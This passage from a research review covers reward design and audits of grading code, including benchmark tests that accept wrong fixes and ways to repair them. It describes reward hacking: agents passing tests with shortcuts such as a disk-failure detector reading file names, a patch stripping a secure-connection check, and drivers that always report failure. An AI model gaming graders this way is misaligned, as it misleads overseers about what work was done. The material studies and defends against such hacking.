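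A later study tested abstractions more closely. Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, had a computer generate them by maximising

$$I(Y;Z) - \beta\, I(X;Z)$$

$X$ is the full set of features, $Y$ is the reward and $Z$ is the simplified description. The first term measures how much information the description contains about the reward, and the second measures how much detail it keeps. A higher $\beta$ produces a coarser description. For example, if a robot loses 2 points for crossing sand and 2.1 for crossing gravel, a coarse description might group both as rough ground.

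People understood the reward's features and weights better when the description allowed a more accurate estimate of the reward. This was true in both tasks, crossing a grid and collecting coloured samples. But such descriptions improved people's understanding of the robot's resulting behaviour only in the grid task. The researchers point out that the colour task used more complicated diagrams, which may explain the difference.

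### Thirty people choose four numbers

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) gave 30 people with reinforcement learning experience a task with a very small reward. Most were doctoral students, and the rest were master's students, advanced undergraduates and one postdoctoral researcher.

An agent has 200 steps on a grid with food in one corner and water in another, and the goal is for it to spend as many steps as possible not hungry. Eating prevents hunger for only one step, and the agent can eat only when it is at the food and not thirsty. After it drinks, it has a 10 percent chance of becoming thirsty again on each step. A good agent therefore eats until it gets thirsty, goes to the water, drinks and comes back.

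Participants wrote the reward by choosing one number for each of four cases: the agent was hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, or neither. They also chose a learning algorithm and its settings. They had about an hour, during which they could train agents, watch them and see a map of where each agent spent its time. The researchers promised a $10 bonus to the people whose agents finished in the top ten.

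The obvious reward, 1 whenever the agent is fed and 0 otherwise, would have worked, and all the available algorithms could learn from it. But 97 percent of participants added shaping, and 53 percent submitted a reward that failed to encode the task. In at least one layout of the food and water, the best policy under such a reward did worse at the real goal than the best policy under the obvious one.

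The researchers checked this with value iteration instead of trial-and-error training. Value iteration works out the best action in every situation by repeated calculation, so the failures came from the reward, or from the discount factor the participant chose with it, and not from bad luck in training.

Whether a reward led to the right behaviour often depended on the layout. When food and water were in adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 rewards worked, but when they were as far apart as possible, only 14 did. The layout changed each time a participant trained a new agent, and participants tried only about four different rewards on average, so some may never have seen their final reward in a difficult layout.

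Booth and colleagues also analysed what participants said while working, and found that 83 percent described ranking the four states by how good each one was. Only 30 percent mentioned how rewards add up over time, although training maximises that total.

### What one participant's reward adds up to

The table shows the obvious reward and two that participants submitted, whom the researchers call P25 and P23.

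| State of the agent | Obvious reward | P25 | P23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −1 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Fed, thirsty | 1 | −0.35 | 0.5 |
| Fed, not thirsty | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Booth and colleagues found that the best policy under P25's reward is to stay at the water and drink forever, even though each number looks sensible on its own. The reward ranks being fed and not thirsty highest, and being hungry and thirsty lowest. Between those, P25 reasoned that avoiding thirst was better than avoiding hunger, presumably because a thirsty agent can't eat.

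A little arithmetic shows why. An agent that stays at the water is always hungry but not thirsty, so it earns about 0.3 per step. Suppose instead that it goes to food $d$ steps away. It earns 0.3 per step on the way there. It then eats for about 10 steps, the average time before it becomes thirsty, and earns 1 for each. On the way back it is hungry and thirsty and loses 1 per step. Its average reward per step is

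$$\frac{0.3d + 10 - d}{2d + 10}$$

In the hardest layout of the smaller grid, which P25 used, the food is nine steps from the water. The agent earns (2.7 + 10 − 9)/28, or about 0.13 per step, for making the trip, less than half of what it gets for staying where it is.

This calculation overestimates the reward from the trip because it assumes that the agent never becomes thirsty on the way to the food. Under the rules, the agent would avoid thirst on the way only about 39 percent of the time. If it turns back whenever it becomes thirsty, the average reward over all trips is slightly below zero. The calculation also leaves out the discount factor, the step spent drinking, and the step when the agent has just eaten but is already thirsty. It may overestimate the reward from staying too, because the agent might sometimes become thirsty between drinks. If that happened on one step in ten, staying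 would earn 0.17 per step, which is still more than a trip without thirst.

The result is the opposite in the easiest layout, where food is three steps away. A lucky trip there earns 0.49 per step, and the average over all trips is about 0.4, so the agent should go and eat. P25's four numbers can therefore produce the right behaviour or none of it, depending on where the food is. Someone who understood the numbers perfectly might still need to see the map to predict what the agent would do.

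Participant P23 remarked that with a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty, the agent would "rather accumulate positive rewards at the water instead of searching for food". But the reward P23 submitted gave 0.5 for exactly that state, and in the hardest layout the best policy under it also stays at the water. The same calculation gives 0.502 per step for a lucky nine-step trip and 0.5 for staying, but including the unlucky trips lowers the average for a trip to about 0.4. Knowing the principle wasn't enough to predict the agent's behaviour, which depended on the actual totals.

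### Is reviewing a reward easier than designing one?

Booth and colleagues studied people designing rewards, which is a different job from reviewing them. A reviewer doesn't have to choose the algorithm and settings, and can concentrate on a single question, such as whether the agent could earn a high reward by never leaving the water. But a designer knows what the reward is supposed to achieve and has usually watched some agents train.

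*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025), which shares two authors with the gridworld study, calls checking whether a reward is correct "equally problematic" to designing it. The researchers offer this as a reason for their work, not as a measurement. The closest measurement is probably Kaufman and colleagues' experiment, in which programmers who only had to review short assertions missed about half of the wrong ones.

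The 53 percent figure therefore isn't an estimate of how many bad rewards a reviewer would approve. The task was also a single small gridworld, and participants had only an hour. But many of the failures came from judging each state on its own, and a reviewer who reads a program term by term could easily make the same mistake, because each term can be reasonable while the total favours useless behaviour.

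Some evidence suggests that practitioners don't often do this kind of calculation. Booth and colleagues separately surveyed 24 practitioners. Eighteen said they had evaluated their most recent reward by watching the agent after training, and only two had calculated the reward for example runs. The Eureka paper's 92 percent figure for trial-and-error design comes from the same survey.

### Why the best policy may not be the one that training finds

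Even if a reviewer correctly calculates the best policy under a reward, training may produce a different one. Booth and colleagues tested this by using four common learning algorithms to train agents on each of 107 rewards that participants had tried. All 107 encoded the right behaviour in the easy layouts.

One of these rewards assigned −0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1 to the four states, in the order of the table. Over all of training, agents using an algorithm called DDQN spent an average of about 232,000 steps fed, while agents using another algorithm, A2C, spent an average of 107. The researchers repeated the comparison 30 times and again found a large gap.

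In a bigger experiment, agents were trained on 5,196 rewards using one algorithm, with only the discount factor changed. Ranking the rewards by results gave almost unrelated orders at discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8, with a correlation of 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order. These results count every step from the start of training, so they reflect both how fast agents learned and how they behaved in the end. Someone who had read only the reward could not have predicted either.

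Comparing a reward with a trusted one doesn't solve this problem. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* measured how far machine-written rewards were from the reference reward, the one that comes with each simulated environment. It used a method called EPIC, which first removes differences due to potential shaping and then converts the correlation $\rho$ between the two rewards into a distance:

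$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

Two rewards that agree perfectly have a distance of 0, and two unrelated ones have a distance of about 0.71. On a set of robot-arm tasks, the rewards from Eureka and two other methods were about 0.2 from the reference (a correlation of 0.92), so they rewarded much the same things as the reference did. But rewards closer to the reference didn't reliably train better policies. The correlation between distance and performance was −0.08 on the arm tasks and 0.08 on a set of simpler movement tasks.

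One reason may be that the study compared only the best reward from each round of the search, which leaves out most of the bad ones. It also measured the distance on situations that a competent policy reaches. Two rewards can agree in those situations but differ in the ones a policy reaches early in training, where they could lead it to learn different behaviour.

### Do people predict better when software adds up the rewards?

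If people mispredict behaviour because they don't add up future rewards, showing them the totals should help. A 124-person experiment tested something close to this. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) first reported it, and *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020) gave a longer account.

The participants watched an agent play a simple strategy game in which it controlled a tank and chose what to attack. It gained points for damaging enemies and lost points for damage to itself or its allies. One group saw reward bars, which split the agent's predicted future score for each possible action into six types, such as points for destroying an enemy fort. A second group saw saliency maps, which highlighted the objects that most affected those predictions. A third group saw both, and a fourth saw neither.

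At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted what the agent would attack. They then saw its choice and any explanation, so an explanation could help only with later decisions. At the end, they described how the agent worked, and the researchers scored their descriptions.

People who saw only the reward bars did not describe the agent significantly better than people who saw neither explanation. Only those who saw both explanations did. But they also had a disproportionately heavy mental load, and in some situations they predicted the agent's next action worse than every other group.

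The participants weren't auditors, and Anderson and colleagues excluded computer science students and anyone who had taken an AI course, so experts might make better use of the same bars. The bars also showed the agent's predicted reward, which might differ from the reward it would actually receive. Even so, participants could describe the agent better and still predict some of its actions worse, so a breakdown by reward term, though very useful for debugging, may not let people foresee behaviour.

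### High scores for movements that don't look like walking

The same difficulty affects rewards that specialists have written for published benchmarks. HumanoidBench, a set of tasks for a simulated humanoid robot, has a reference reward for walking that multiplies together scores for how upright the robot is, how close its forward speed is to 1 metre per second, and how little effort it uses. This formula is easy to understand and sounds like a fair description of walking.

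*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* looked at 67 policies that automated reward searches had produced for HumanoidBench's walking and crawling tasks. Nine of them earned more than 75 percent of the reference reward. Human raters gave all nine no more than 2 out of 5 for moving the way a person would expect, and some of the robots flailed wildly.

Learning algorithms sometimes find strange solutions that nobody could have planned, so the researchers also wrote two movement routines by hand. One made the robot hop while facing backwards, and the other made it rock in place. Both earned about as much reward as the trained policies, which shows that the problem is in the reward itself and not only in how the policies learned.

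A careful reader might have predicted the hopping, since nothing in the description above requires the robot to take steps or face the way it is going. The rocking is much harder to predict, because the reward depends on forward speed and a reader would probably assume that this rules out staying in one place.

Nearly all the humanoid policies looked unnatural, with 70 of 73 ratings at the bottom of the scale. A high score was no sign of normal walking or crawling, though the ratings don't show that high-scoring policies were worse than others. The two raters agreed less about naturalness than about whether a robot had completed its task, so acceptable movement may be harder to define on other tasks.

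A policy for Assistax, the set of simulated care tasks described earlier, had a more serious problem. It was supposed to scratch a patient's itch and scored well on the reference reward, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain. The reference reward includes terms for contact force, so someone who read the list of terms might have concluded that it covered this danger. To check, they would have had to calculate how much reward a policy lost for pressing that hard and how much it could still gain from the other terms.

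### The same gap in learned reward models

The people who provide training data can introduce the same problem into learned reward models. Booth and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Bradley Knox and Peter Stone in which non-experts trained agents by giving them feedback. These trainers also tended to judge the present moment and ignore how rewards would add up. A network trained on such feedback could learn a reward very like P25's, but without the four numbers that a reader could inspect.

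Comparisons of equally long clips can't settle whether an ordinary step should earn 0.1 or −0.1, because only the difference between the two clips' scores matters. The sign could matter a lot in a task that ends when the agent succeeds. An agent that earns a little on every step may do best by delaying success, while one that loses a little on every step has a reason to finish quickly.

A learned model's numbers can also look worse than the behaviour they produce, as Michaud and colleagues found in their grid world.

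An auditor can use the water-and-food calculation with either kind of reward, but code makes it easier to think of the right comparison. Someone who reads in the code that a hungry agent earns 0.3 for standing at the water has a reason to ask what happens if it never leaves, whereas someone testing a network would have to think of that question unprompted.

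## What audits of grading code have found

The best evidence on whether people catch mistakes in reward code comes from graders for coding agents. In a typical task, an agent edits some software, and tests that any programmer can read determine whether it earns its reward. The makers of some large task sets had people check the tasks before release, and other people later rechecked them, which makes it possible to count some of the mistakes the first reviewers missed.

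Unlike robot rewards, these graders usually score finished work rather than each step. Many are part of benchmarks, which measure agents rather than train them, although training sets use the same format. A grader that rejects correct work penalises an agent for doing what it was told, and a grader that accepts incorrect work allows reward hacking.

### Three reviewers for every task

SWE-bench, a benchmark released in 2023, takes its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task pairs a real bug report with the tests that came with the developers' fix. Some tests fail before the fix and pass after it, and others check that nothing else has broken. The agent sees the bug report and the code, but not the tests.

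OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 Python developers checked 1,699 SWE-bench tasks. The developers qualified by passing a test based on 50 tasks that OpenAI's engineers had labelled. Three developers then rated each task separately, from 0 to 3, on whether the description was too vague and whether the tests would reject valid solutions. OpenAI kept the worst of the three ratings and dropped any task that scored 2 or more. This and a few other checks removed 68.3 percent of the tasks, and 500 of the rest became SWE-bench Verified.

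The developers had no separate rating for tests that accept wrong solutions. They could report such tests only in a free-text field for other major problems.

Eighteen months later, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported a second review of 138 of the 500 tasks, all of which its model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any problem they reported. They found that at least 59.4 percent of the 138 tasks, about 82, had flaws that caused correct solutions to be rejected. In 35.5 percent, the tests required a particular way of writing the solution. In 18.8 percent, they checked for things the description never mentioned, and the other 5.1 percent had miscellaneous problems.

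In one task, the tests import a function named `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the task description. A correct solution that uses another name fails before any test runs. The import is a single line in the test file, and all three original reviewers let the task through.

The 59.4 percent figure doesn't apply to the whole set, because the audit covered only hard tasks, and faulty tests make tasks hard to pass. But even if the other 362 tasks were all sound, about 16 percent of the set would have a serious flaw that three reviewers missed or considered minor.

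Some of these flaws come from using tests that were written for another purpose. A developer who writes a test for their own fix has no reason to allow for other solutions. In another of the flawed tasks, the original change fixed three bugs and the tests covered all three, but the task description mentioned only one. Someone writing a reward specifically for a task would probably make fewer of these mistakes.

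### Repairing SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI advised developers to switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, which has 731 public tasks. According to *SWE-Bench Pro*, a professional software engineer had reviewed every problem, clarified its description and removed ambiguous tests. Five months later, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30 percent of the tasks were broken, and OpenAI withdrew its advice.

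An automated filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks for this audit. AI agents investigated them and a researcher made the final decisions, marking 200 as broken. In a separate review, five engineers checked each task and marked 249 as broken. The two methods disagreed most about tests that check too little. The engineers chose this as the most common problem for 9.4 percent of the benchmark, compared with 4.1 percent for the agents.

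Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, then reviewed all 731 tasks. They repaired 391 and removed 89, a total of 480. The table counts each task once, under its main defect.

| Main defect | Repaired | Removed | Usual effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The grading set-up or container decides the result | 228 | 19 | Rejects correct work |
| The tests require something the description leaves out | 119 | 22 | Rejects correct work |
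| The description contradicts the tests | 10 | 5 | Rejects correct work |
| The tests check too little, or check incidental details | 1 | 33 | Accepts incomplete work |
| The description gives away the solution or the tests | 18 | 4 | Makes the task too easy |
| Other | 15 | 6 | Varies |

The total, 66 percent of the set, overstates how often the benchmark gave wrong grades. In 223 of the repaired tasks, the only individual change was to files that control how the tests run. Many of these files ran all of a project's tests when only a few were needed, which could exhaust the computer's memory. In such cases, someone reading the tests would find nothing wrong with them.

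Other defects were small but had large effects. One task asked for a program that lists the applications on a Mac. When an application's name was unreadable, the tests expected "Sample", but the instructions led agents to report "Sample.app". None of the agents tested on the original version solved it. Once the description said to remove ".app", all five agents tested on the task succeeded.

### How often do tests accept a wrong fix?

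In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) looked for the error that SWE-bench Verified's reviewers were not asked to rate. The audit first came out in June 2026, and the results here are from the November revision.

The audit compares each solution with a reference fix, the one the project's developers actually made. A task counts as hackable if its tests accept a patch, meaning a set of changes to the code, that behaves differently from the reference. The check has four steps:

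1. An attacking model sees the bug report, the tests for the bug and the first 30 lines of the reference fix. It proposes up to three patches that should pass the tests without solving the problem.
2. The benchmark's own software runs the patches that the model is fairly confident in and records which ones pass.
3. A program compares the changed lines with the reference and discards any patch that is really the same fix.
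4. For the rest, another model writes a script that tries the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs. The script runs on the patch and twice on the reference, so that random variation doesn't count as a difference.

Rajan audited 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified by having a model attack their tests. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 hacked 11 tasks (22.4 percent), and the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 hacked an average of 57.8 percent over three runs. The tests were the same, so the hackability rate depends on the attacker as well as the code. A grader that seems sound now may fail against a later, stronger model.

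Without the comparison with the reference, Sonnet 4's rate would have been 28.6 percent, because on three tasks the supposed hack was the correct fix. Even when Sonnet 5.5 couldn't see any of the reference, 31 percent of its passing patches matched it.

A patch can behave differently from the reference and still be a reasonable solution, so a stricter count includes only tasks where the behavior differs on an input that the bug report describes.

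| Attacker | Hackable, any input tried | Hackable, input from the bug report |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Sonnet 5.5, not shown the reference | 32.0% | 10.2% |

A person also read all of Sonnet 4's passing patches, and counting only those that looked like clear hacks gives a rate of 16.3 percent. The sample is small and covers only two of the 12 projects, so none of these rates can be applied to the whole benchmark with much confidence. But the lowest rate is still about one task in twelve, although three people had checked every task.

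The repaired SWE-Bench Pro had the same weakness. Rajan attacked 100 of its 642 remaining tasks with Sonnet 5.5, making one attempt with the tests hidden and one with them visible. A wrong patch passed on 23 tasks. One of these patches was supposed to add a security setting that blocked untrusted input, but it blocked only the two examples in the test. For each of the 23, Rajan produced a new test that the reference solution passes and the wrong patch fails. The engineers who worked with Dan and colleagues had mostly corrected graders that rejected good work, and they removed tasks with weak tests instead of writing new tests, so this result doesn't mean the repair was careless.

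An attacker asked to cheat also finds far more wrong patches than ordinary agents submit. Rajan checked 1,344 passing patches from five leading models on the public leaderboard of DeepSWE, another coding benchmark, and confirmed 12 as wrong, or 0.9 percent. Rajan also cites a separate audit, TestJack, that rejected 43.5 percent of passing attempts on the same benchmark. The two audits looked at different attempts and used different rules for calling one wrong, so the true share of passing attempts that are wrong remains very uncertain.

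### Wrong fixes in training data

Flaws that distort benchmark scores can also teach an agent the wrong behaviour when they occur in training, so Rajan examined the examples used to train a coding model called SWE-agent-LM-32B. Its makers released 5,016 recorded sessions from a collection of tasks called SWE-smith. They kept each session because its patch passed the tests, so the tests determined what the model learned from.

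Of 873 patches whose text differed from the reference fix, 169 gave a different result on a case mentioned in the task description. Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed those 169 and judged 60 to be wrong fixes, 91 harmless and 18 unclear. So the tests had rewarded a wrong fix in 6.9 percent of the sample. One wrong fix included code to skip the exact item that the test checked. Another removed a login service's check for a secure connection.

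All the reviewers were models. A second one, Claude Sonnet 5.5, agreed that 56 of the 60 patches were wrong and marked 32 others as wrong, which gives a range of 6.4 to 10.5 percent. Both models come from the same company and could make the same mistakes. However, for 55 of the 60 patches, Rajan also has a test that the reference passes and the patch fails. This proves that the two behave differently, but deciding whether the difference matters still takes judgement.

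The sample also left out patches identical to the reference, which made up about 7 percent of those Rajan could extract. Including them would lower the 6.9 percent figure to about 6.4 percent.

A similar check on R2E-Gym, another training set, found wrong fixes in 26 of 485 examples, or 5.4 percent.

### Are machine-written graders worse?

People working on the underlying projects wrote the tests in SWE-bench and SWE-Bench Pro. If machine-written reward code is harder to trust, machine-written graders should have more flaws than human-written ones. The closest available comparison comes from command-line agent tasks.

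*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of 1,860 tasks graded by code. Three leading models tried to pass each task's checks without doing the work and without seeing the grader. A language model then judged whether each passing attempt was a shortcut or an honest solution. The audit found that 409 tasks, or 22 percent, were hackable. People checked the first 49 tasks with a confirmed shortcut and found no false alarms.

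Earlier papers from the same group give lower counts for what appears to be the same audit, with the same 3,632 recorded shortcuts. *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026) lists 331 hackable tasks, and *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) lists 323. The safest estimate seems to be that between a sixth and a little over a fifth of the audited tasks were hackable. For the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, the counts range from 13 to 47.

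Most of the tasks came from SETA, a collection generated by software. Bercovich and colleagues counted 17.5 percent of SETA's 1,376 tasks as hackable, compared with 13 to 24 percent in the four other sets. Zeng and colleagues' numbers work out to about 17 percent for SETA and 35 percent for the others combined. Zhong and colleagues describe benchmark graders as typically hand-written, so this audit provides no evidence that machine-made graders are worse. The comparison isn't fair, though, because the sets contain different tasks, and easy tasks may leave less room for shortcuts.

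In 2,243 of the recorded shortcuts, the agent submitted something that passed the tests but contained no real logic. For example, one agent had to write a program that detects failing disks from diagnostic data. Its program ignored the data and relied on the file names, one of which included the word "failing".

Stronger attackers did better here too. In a later test, before Zeng and colleagues strengthened the graders, Claude Opus 5 found a shortcut in 89 of 102 Terminal-Bench tasks within three attempts.

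Some graders combine human and machine work. *SWE-rebench V2* (2026) describes 32,079 tasks that an automated process assembled from real software changes, with no manual checking. Rajan sampled 384 rewarded solutions to tasks from this collection and judged 9 (2.3 percent) to be wrong. In two of the nine, the tests covered only unrelated work from the same software change, so a patch could leave the bug unfixed and still earn the reward. The rate is lower than for SWE-smith, but the two can't be compared directly because Rajan used a less intensive search and a stricter review here.

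People also introduce this kind of mismatch when they write tests for a specific task. *Benchmarks as Software* found a mismatch between instructions and checks in 57 percent of the 28 Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks that needed revision. One grader required a database file to stay byte-for-byte identical, a requirement that was not in the instructions. Another 43 percent of the tasks had broken because something outside them had changed, such as a software package or a web page, so a reviewer could have correctly found nothing wrong with their graders on the day of release.

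### Faults that appeared during training

The developers of Avalon-M1, a model trained to work in teams of agents, checked their training environments beforehand but still had to merge 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories during training. Many of these fixes dealt with crashes and timeouts, not mistakes in the reward. But in 60 environments, feedback or error messages revealed some of the reference answer, and in 34 the grader gave wrong results or the task was broken. *Avalon-M1* reports that many kinds of fault first appeared in the agents' recorded sessions, not in code review.

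Sixteen environments gave a lot of credit for a trivial answer. In one, agents had to write a graphics driver, and 93 percent of the visible test cases for one function were supposed to end in failure. A driver could therefore score well by always reporting failure. The three best-scoring drivers, with scores of 0.71 to 0.76, got about 80 percent of their points this way, while the best driver that didn't do this scored 0.37. Each test case was reasonable on its own, so a reader could have foreseen the problem only by counting how many were supposed to end in failure.

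Another grader asked whether pieces of cryptographic data were valid. For each group of cases, it calculated

$$\text{score} = p_{\text{valid}} \times p_{\text{invalid}}$$

where $p_{\text{valid}}$ is the share of valid cases the program got right and $p_{\text{invalid}}$ is the share of invalid cases it got right. A program that calls everything valid scores 1 × 0, or nothing, so the formula seems to rule out guessing. But a program that flips a coin scores about 0.5 × 0.5, or a quarter of the marks. The developers simulated this guesser and found that it would earn about 12,200 points, eight times as many as a partly working reference program. As with the water-and-food rewards, a reader could understand the rule completely and still miss what it paid for, unless they tried out the right strategy.

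### Reading the graders and running them

The repair of SWE-Bench Pro allows a rough comparison between finding defects by reading tasks and finding them by running agents. Dan and colleagues had a language model read each task's description, tests and reference fix without running anything, which led to flags on 161 tasks. They also ran four combinations of model and agent software on every task and had a model examine the failures. This flagged 54 tasks, 39 of which the reading had missed. Some defects were found only when a capable agent wrote a sensible solution and the tests rejected it.

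Engineers rejected the flags on 45 of the 200 tasks, most often because the description didn't actually give away the solution. A final pass over the whole set found 94 more descriptions that left out something the tests required.

Auditors can also run a grader on answers they know are wrong. Rajan did this for 40 scientific tasks by spoiling correct results in simple ways, such as shuffling the rows or adding noise. Five graders accepted clearly wrong results. One of them checked only the number of rows and the smallest value in each table, so it accepted tables that were missing other important values. Someone reading that grader's code could have seen how little it checked, but the attacking models had not found this flaw or any of the other four.

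Readable code didn't prevent these defects. Auditors found and counted many of them by running the code, which they could also do with a learned reward model. The counts also depend on having a reference solution, which shows independently what correct work does. An auditor of a chatbot's reward model might discover that it favours padding, but usually has no reference answer for measuring how often its judgements are wrong. If a neural network graded the same software patches, auditors could use the same references to count its mistakes. None of these audits tried this, so they can't show which kind of grader would make fewer mistakes.

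Readable code helped the engineers reviewing SWE-Bench Pro check each other's decisions. They had to cite the file and line behind each decision, so a colleague could read the same line and disagree.

### The cost per task

Dan and colleagues report that 23 engineers spent 404 hours on their review. That is about 33 minutes for each of the 731 tasks, or two hours for each of the 200 that the two model-assisted audits had flagged. The total excludes the cost of running the models, which did much of the initial sorting.

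Reviewing the 807,693 tasks in SWE-Universe at 33 minutes each would take about 446,000 hours, or more than 220 years of full-time work. That is over three times the earlier estimate, which allowed ten minutes to read each script. Automated comparison is much cheaper. Rajan spent $45.88 on model fees to compare 876 SWE-smith patches with their references, or about 5 cents each. At that price, checking one patch for every task in SWE-Universe would cost roughly $42,000. Running the code would cost extra, and someone would still have to decide which differences were mistakes.

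## When a flaw is found, which kind of reward is easier to correct?

Correcting a reward takes three steps, and reward code has a large advantage in the first, a smaller one in the second and almost none in the third.

| Step | Reward code | Learned reward model | Vision-language score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the reward | Edit a line | Collect counterexamples and retrain, or edit the last layer | Change the prompt, the frames or the model |
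| Check the new reward | Rerun it on stored rollouts | Test it for the old flaw and for new biases | Rescore videos that people have labelled |
| Check the behaviour | Retrain the policy | Retrain the policy | Retrain the policy |

### One weight and three behaviours

Editing one line of code can change which behaviour earns the most total reward. Suppose a robot arm gets 1 point for each cube it puts in a bin and loses $w$ points each time it knocks something over. If it works fast, it places 10 cubes per episode and knocks over 4 things, so it earns $10 - 4w$. If it works carefully, it places 7 cubes and knocks over 1 thing, so it earns $7 - w$. It can also stand still and earn nothing.

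| Penalty $w$ | Fast | Careful | Standing still |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.6 | 6.9 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 6.4 | 6.1 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 5.6 | 5.9 | 0 |
| 8 | −22 | −1 | 0 |

Raising the penalty for each accident ninefold, from 0.1 to 0.9, still leaves working fast as the best choice. The much smaller increase from 0.9 to 1.1 makes careful work the best choice. An engineer who sets the penalty at 8 to be safe gets a reward that favours doing nothing.

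The engineer can calculate the switching point, $w = 1$, from two stored rollouts without training anything. But if the robot never stood still in any stored rollout, the edit would look like a success when the engineer reran the reward with a penalty of 8, because careful work would score well above fast work.

*Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Function Encoders* (2024) gives an even simpler example. An agent whose reward is $cx$, where $x$ is its position, should go right if $c$ is positive and left if $c$ is negative. Most small changes to $c$ leave the best behaviour the same, but one that changes its sign reverses it. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) proves that when several actions tie for best, an arbitrarily small change in the reward can break the tie. This result applies to learned rewards too, but a neural network has no single penalty $w$ that an engineer can solve for.

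### A length penalty with side effects

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, show how a readable edit can go wrong in practice. They wanted shorter answers from a chatbot, so they subtracted a penalty from the score of a learned reward model:

$$\tilde{R} = R_{\text{RM}} - \lambda \, \frac{n}{100}$$

Here $R_{\text{RM}}$ is the reward model's score, $n$ is the number of tokens in the answer and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. With $\lambda = 4$, an answer gains 2 points for being 50 tokens shorter.

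They trained a small Llama model with $\lambda$ set to 0, 4 and 8, using four runs for each value. The penalty shortened the answers, but it also made the model express more confidence and get fewer open-ended factual questions right. Its multiple-choice scores held steady. Without the penalty, neither confidence nor accuracy changed, so the penalty caused both effects.

Lamparth and colleagues explain that when one way of earning reward becomes less effective, training pushes the policy harder toward the others. Nobody could have foreseen the overconfidence from the penalty alone, because the penalty depends only on length. The incentive to sound confident presumably came from the neural part of the reward. If the whole reward had been code, a reader could at least have listed the other terms that the policy might exploit.

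### Repairing a grader

The best evidence on repairing reward code comes from graders for coding agents. When a grader accepts a wrong patch, the usual repair is to add a test that the patch fails. The reference fix must also pass the new test, or the test will reject correct work.

Rajan, whose audit had found the flawed graders, asked Claude Sonnet 4, now an old model, to write such tests. The reference fix failed 65 (61.9 percent) of the 105 tests that gave a clear result on it. Six faulty tests that were examined more closely had ordinary bugs, such as a wrong import path or an assertion that stated the opposite of a function's documented behaviour.

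Running the tests was more reliable than having another language model read them and predict whether they would block the wrong patch. Even after tests that failed when run on the reference fix had been discarded, the model wrongly predicted that a test would work in 16 of the 42 cases where that prediction could be checked by running the test (38 percent). In all 16, the wrong patch passed the new test. Without that filter, the model counted 7 of 8 flawed tasks as repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one.

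Repair worked much better once the final decision depended on running the code. Rajan confirmed 324 wrong fixes in the SWE-smith training data and, for 290 of them, obtained a verified test, which passes on the reference and fails on the wrong fix. No test did both for the other 34. A verified test shows only that the grader now rejects one particular wrong fix, and Rajan doesn't claim that training with the repaired graders produces a better agent.

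The code that carries out repairs can also have bugs. In some of Rajan's runs, the program read its list of wrong patches from a file that a later experiment had overwritten, so 19 of its 20 targets differed from the patches the audit had confirmed. No error message appeared.

Zeng and colleagues repaired graders in repeated rounds, with one model attacking each new version and another fixing it. Fixing one weakness often exposed another. They also found repairs can easily make a grader too strict. Honest attempts by Claude Opus 5 earned the reward 91.2 percent of the time when the researchers checked every repair against correct work, but only 71.2 percent when they skipped all their checks.

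### Teaching a reward model with counterexamples

The usual way to correct a learned reward model is to train it further on examples that contradict the flaw. He et al. did this for the biases that their RewardExplainer system had found. They took pairs of answers in which people had preferred one and rewrote the other to include a suspicious feature, such as padding. They then trained the reward model to keep preferring the answer people had chosen.

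In the control condition, each reward model received the same amount of ordinary preference data instead. The table shows how often each model preferred a sound answer to a flawed one on RewardHackBench, a test of resistance to reward hacking.

| Reward model | Before | After ordinary data | After targeted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 70.2% | 74.8% | 77.8% |
| RM-Mistral | 70.2% | 76.2% | 78.7% |
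| Skywork V2 | 76.9% | 77.6% | 78.0% |

Targeted data gave the best result for all three, but ordinary data alone produced more than half of each gain. As side effects, RM-Mistral's score on a general test fell from 63.5 to 62.2, and Skywork's score on flattering answers fell from 79.5 to 77.1. Correcting how a neural network scores padding can change how it scores flattery, so engineers have to retest everything they care about. In a program, changing the term for padding can't change what a separate term gives for flattery.

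The side effects can be small. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), similar training reduced a bias towards long answers from 60.1 to 45.2 percent, compared with 33.7 percent for people, and lowered the score on a general test by about 0.9 percent. The side effects can also cancel out the benefit. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) changed how much each training example counted. In one version, accuracy rose from 44.3 to 57.9 percent on hard comparisons but fell from 87.7 to 71.7 percent on easy ones, leaving the reward model slightly worse overall.

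### Editing the last layer

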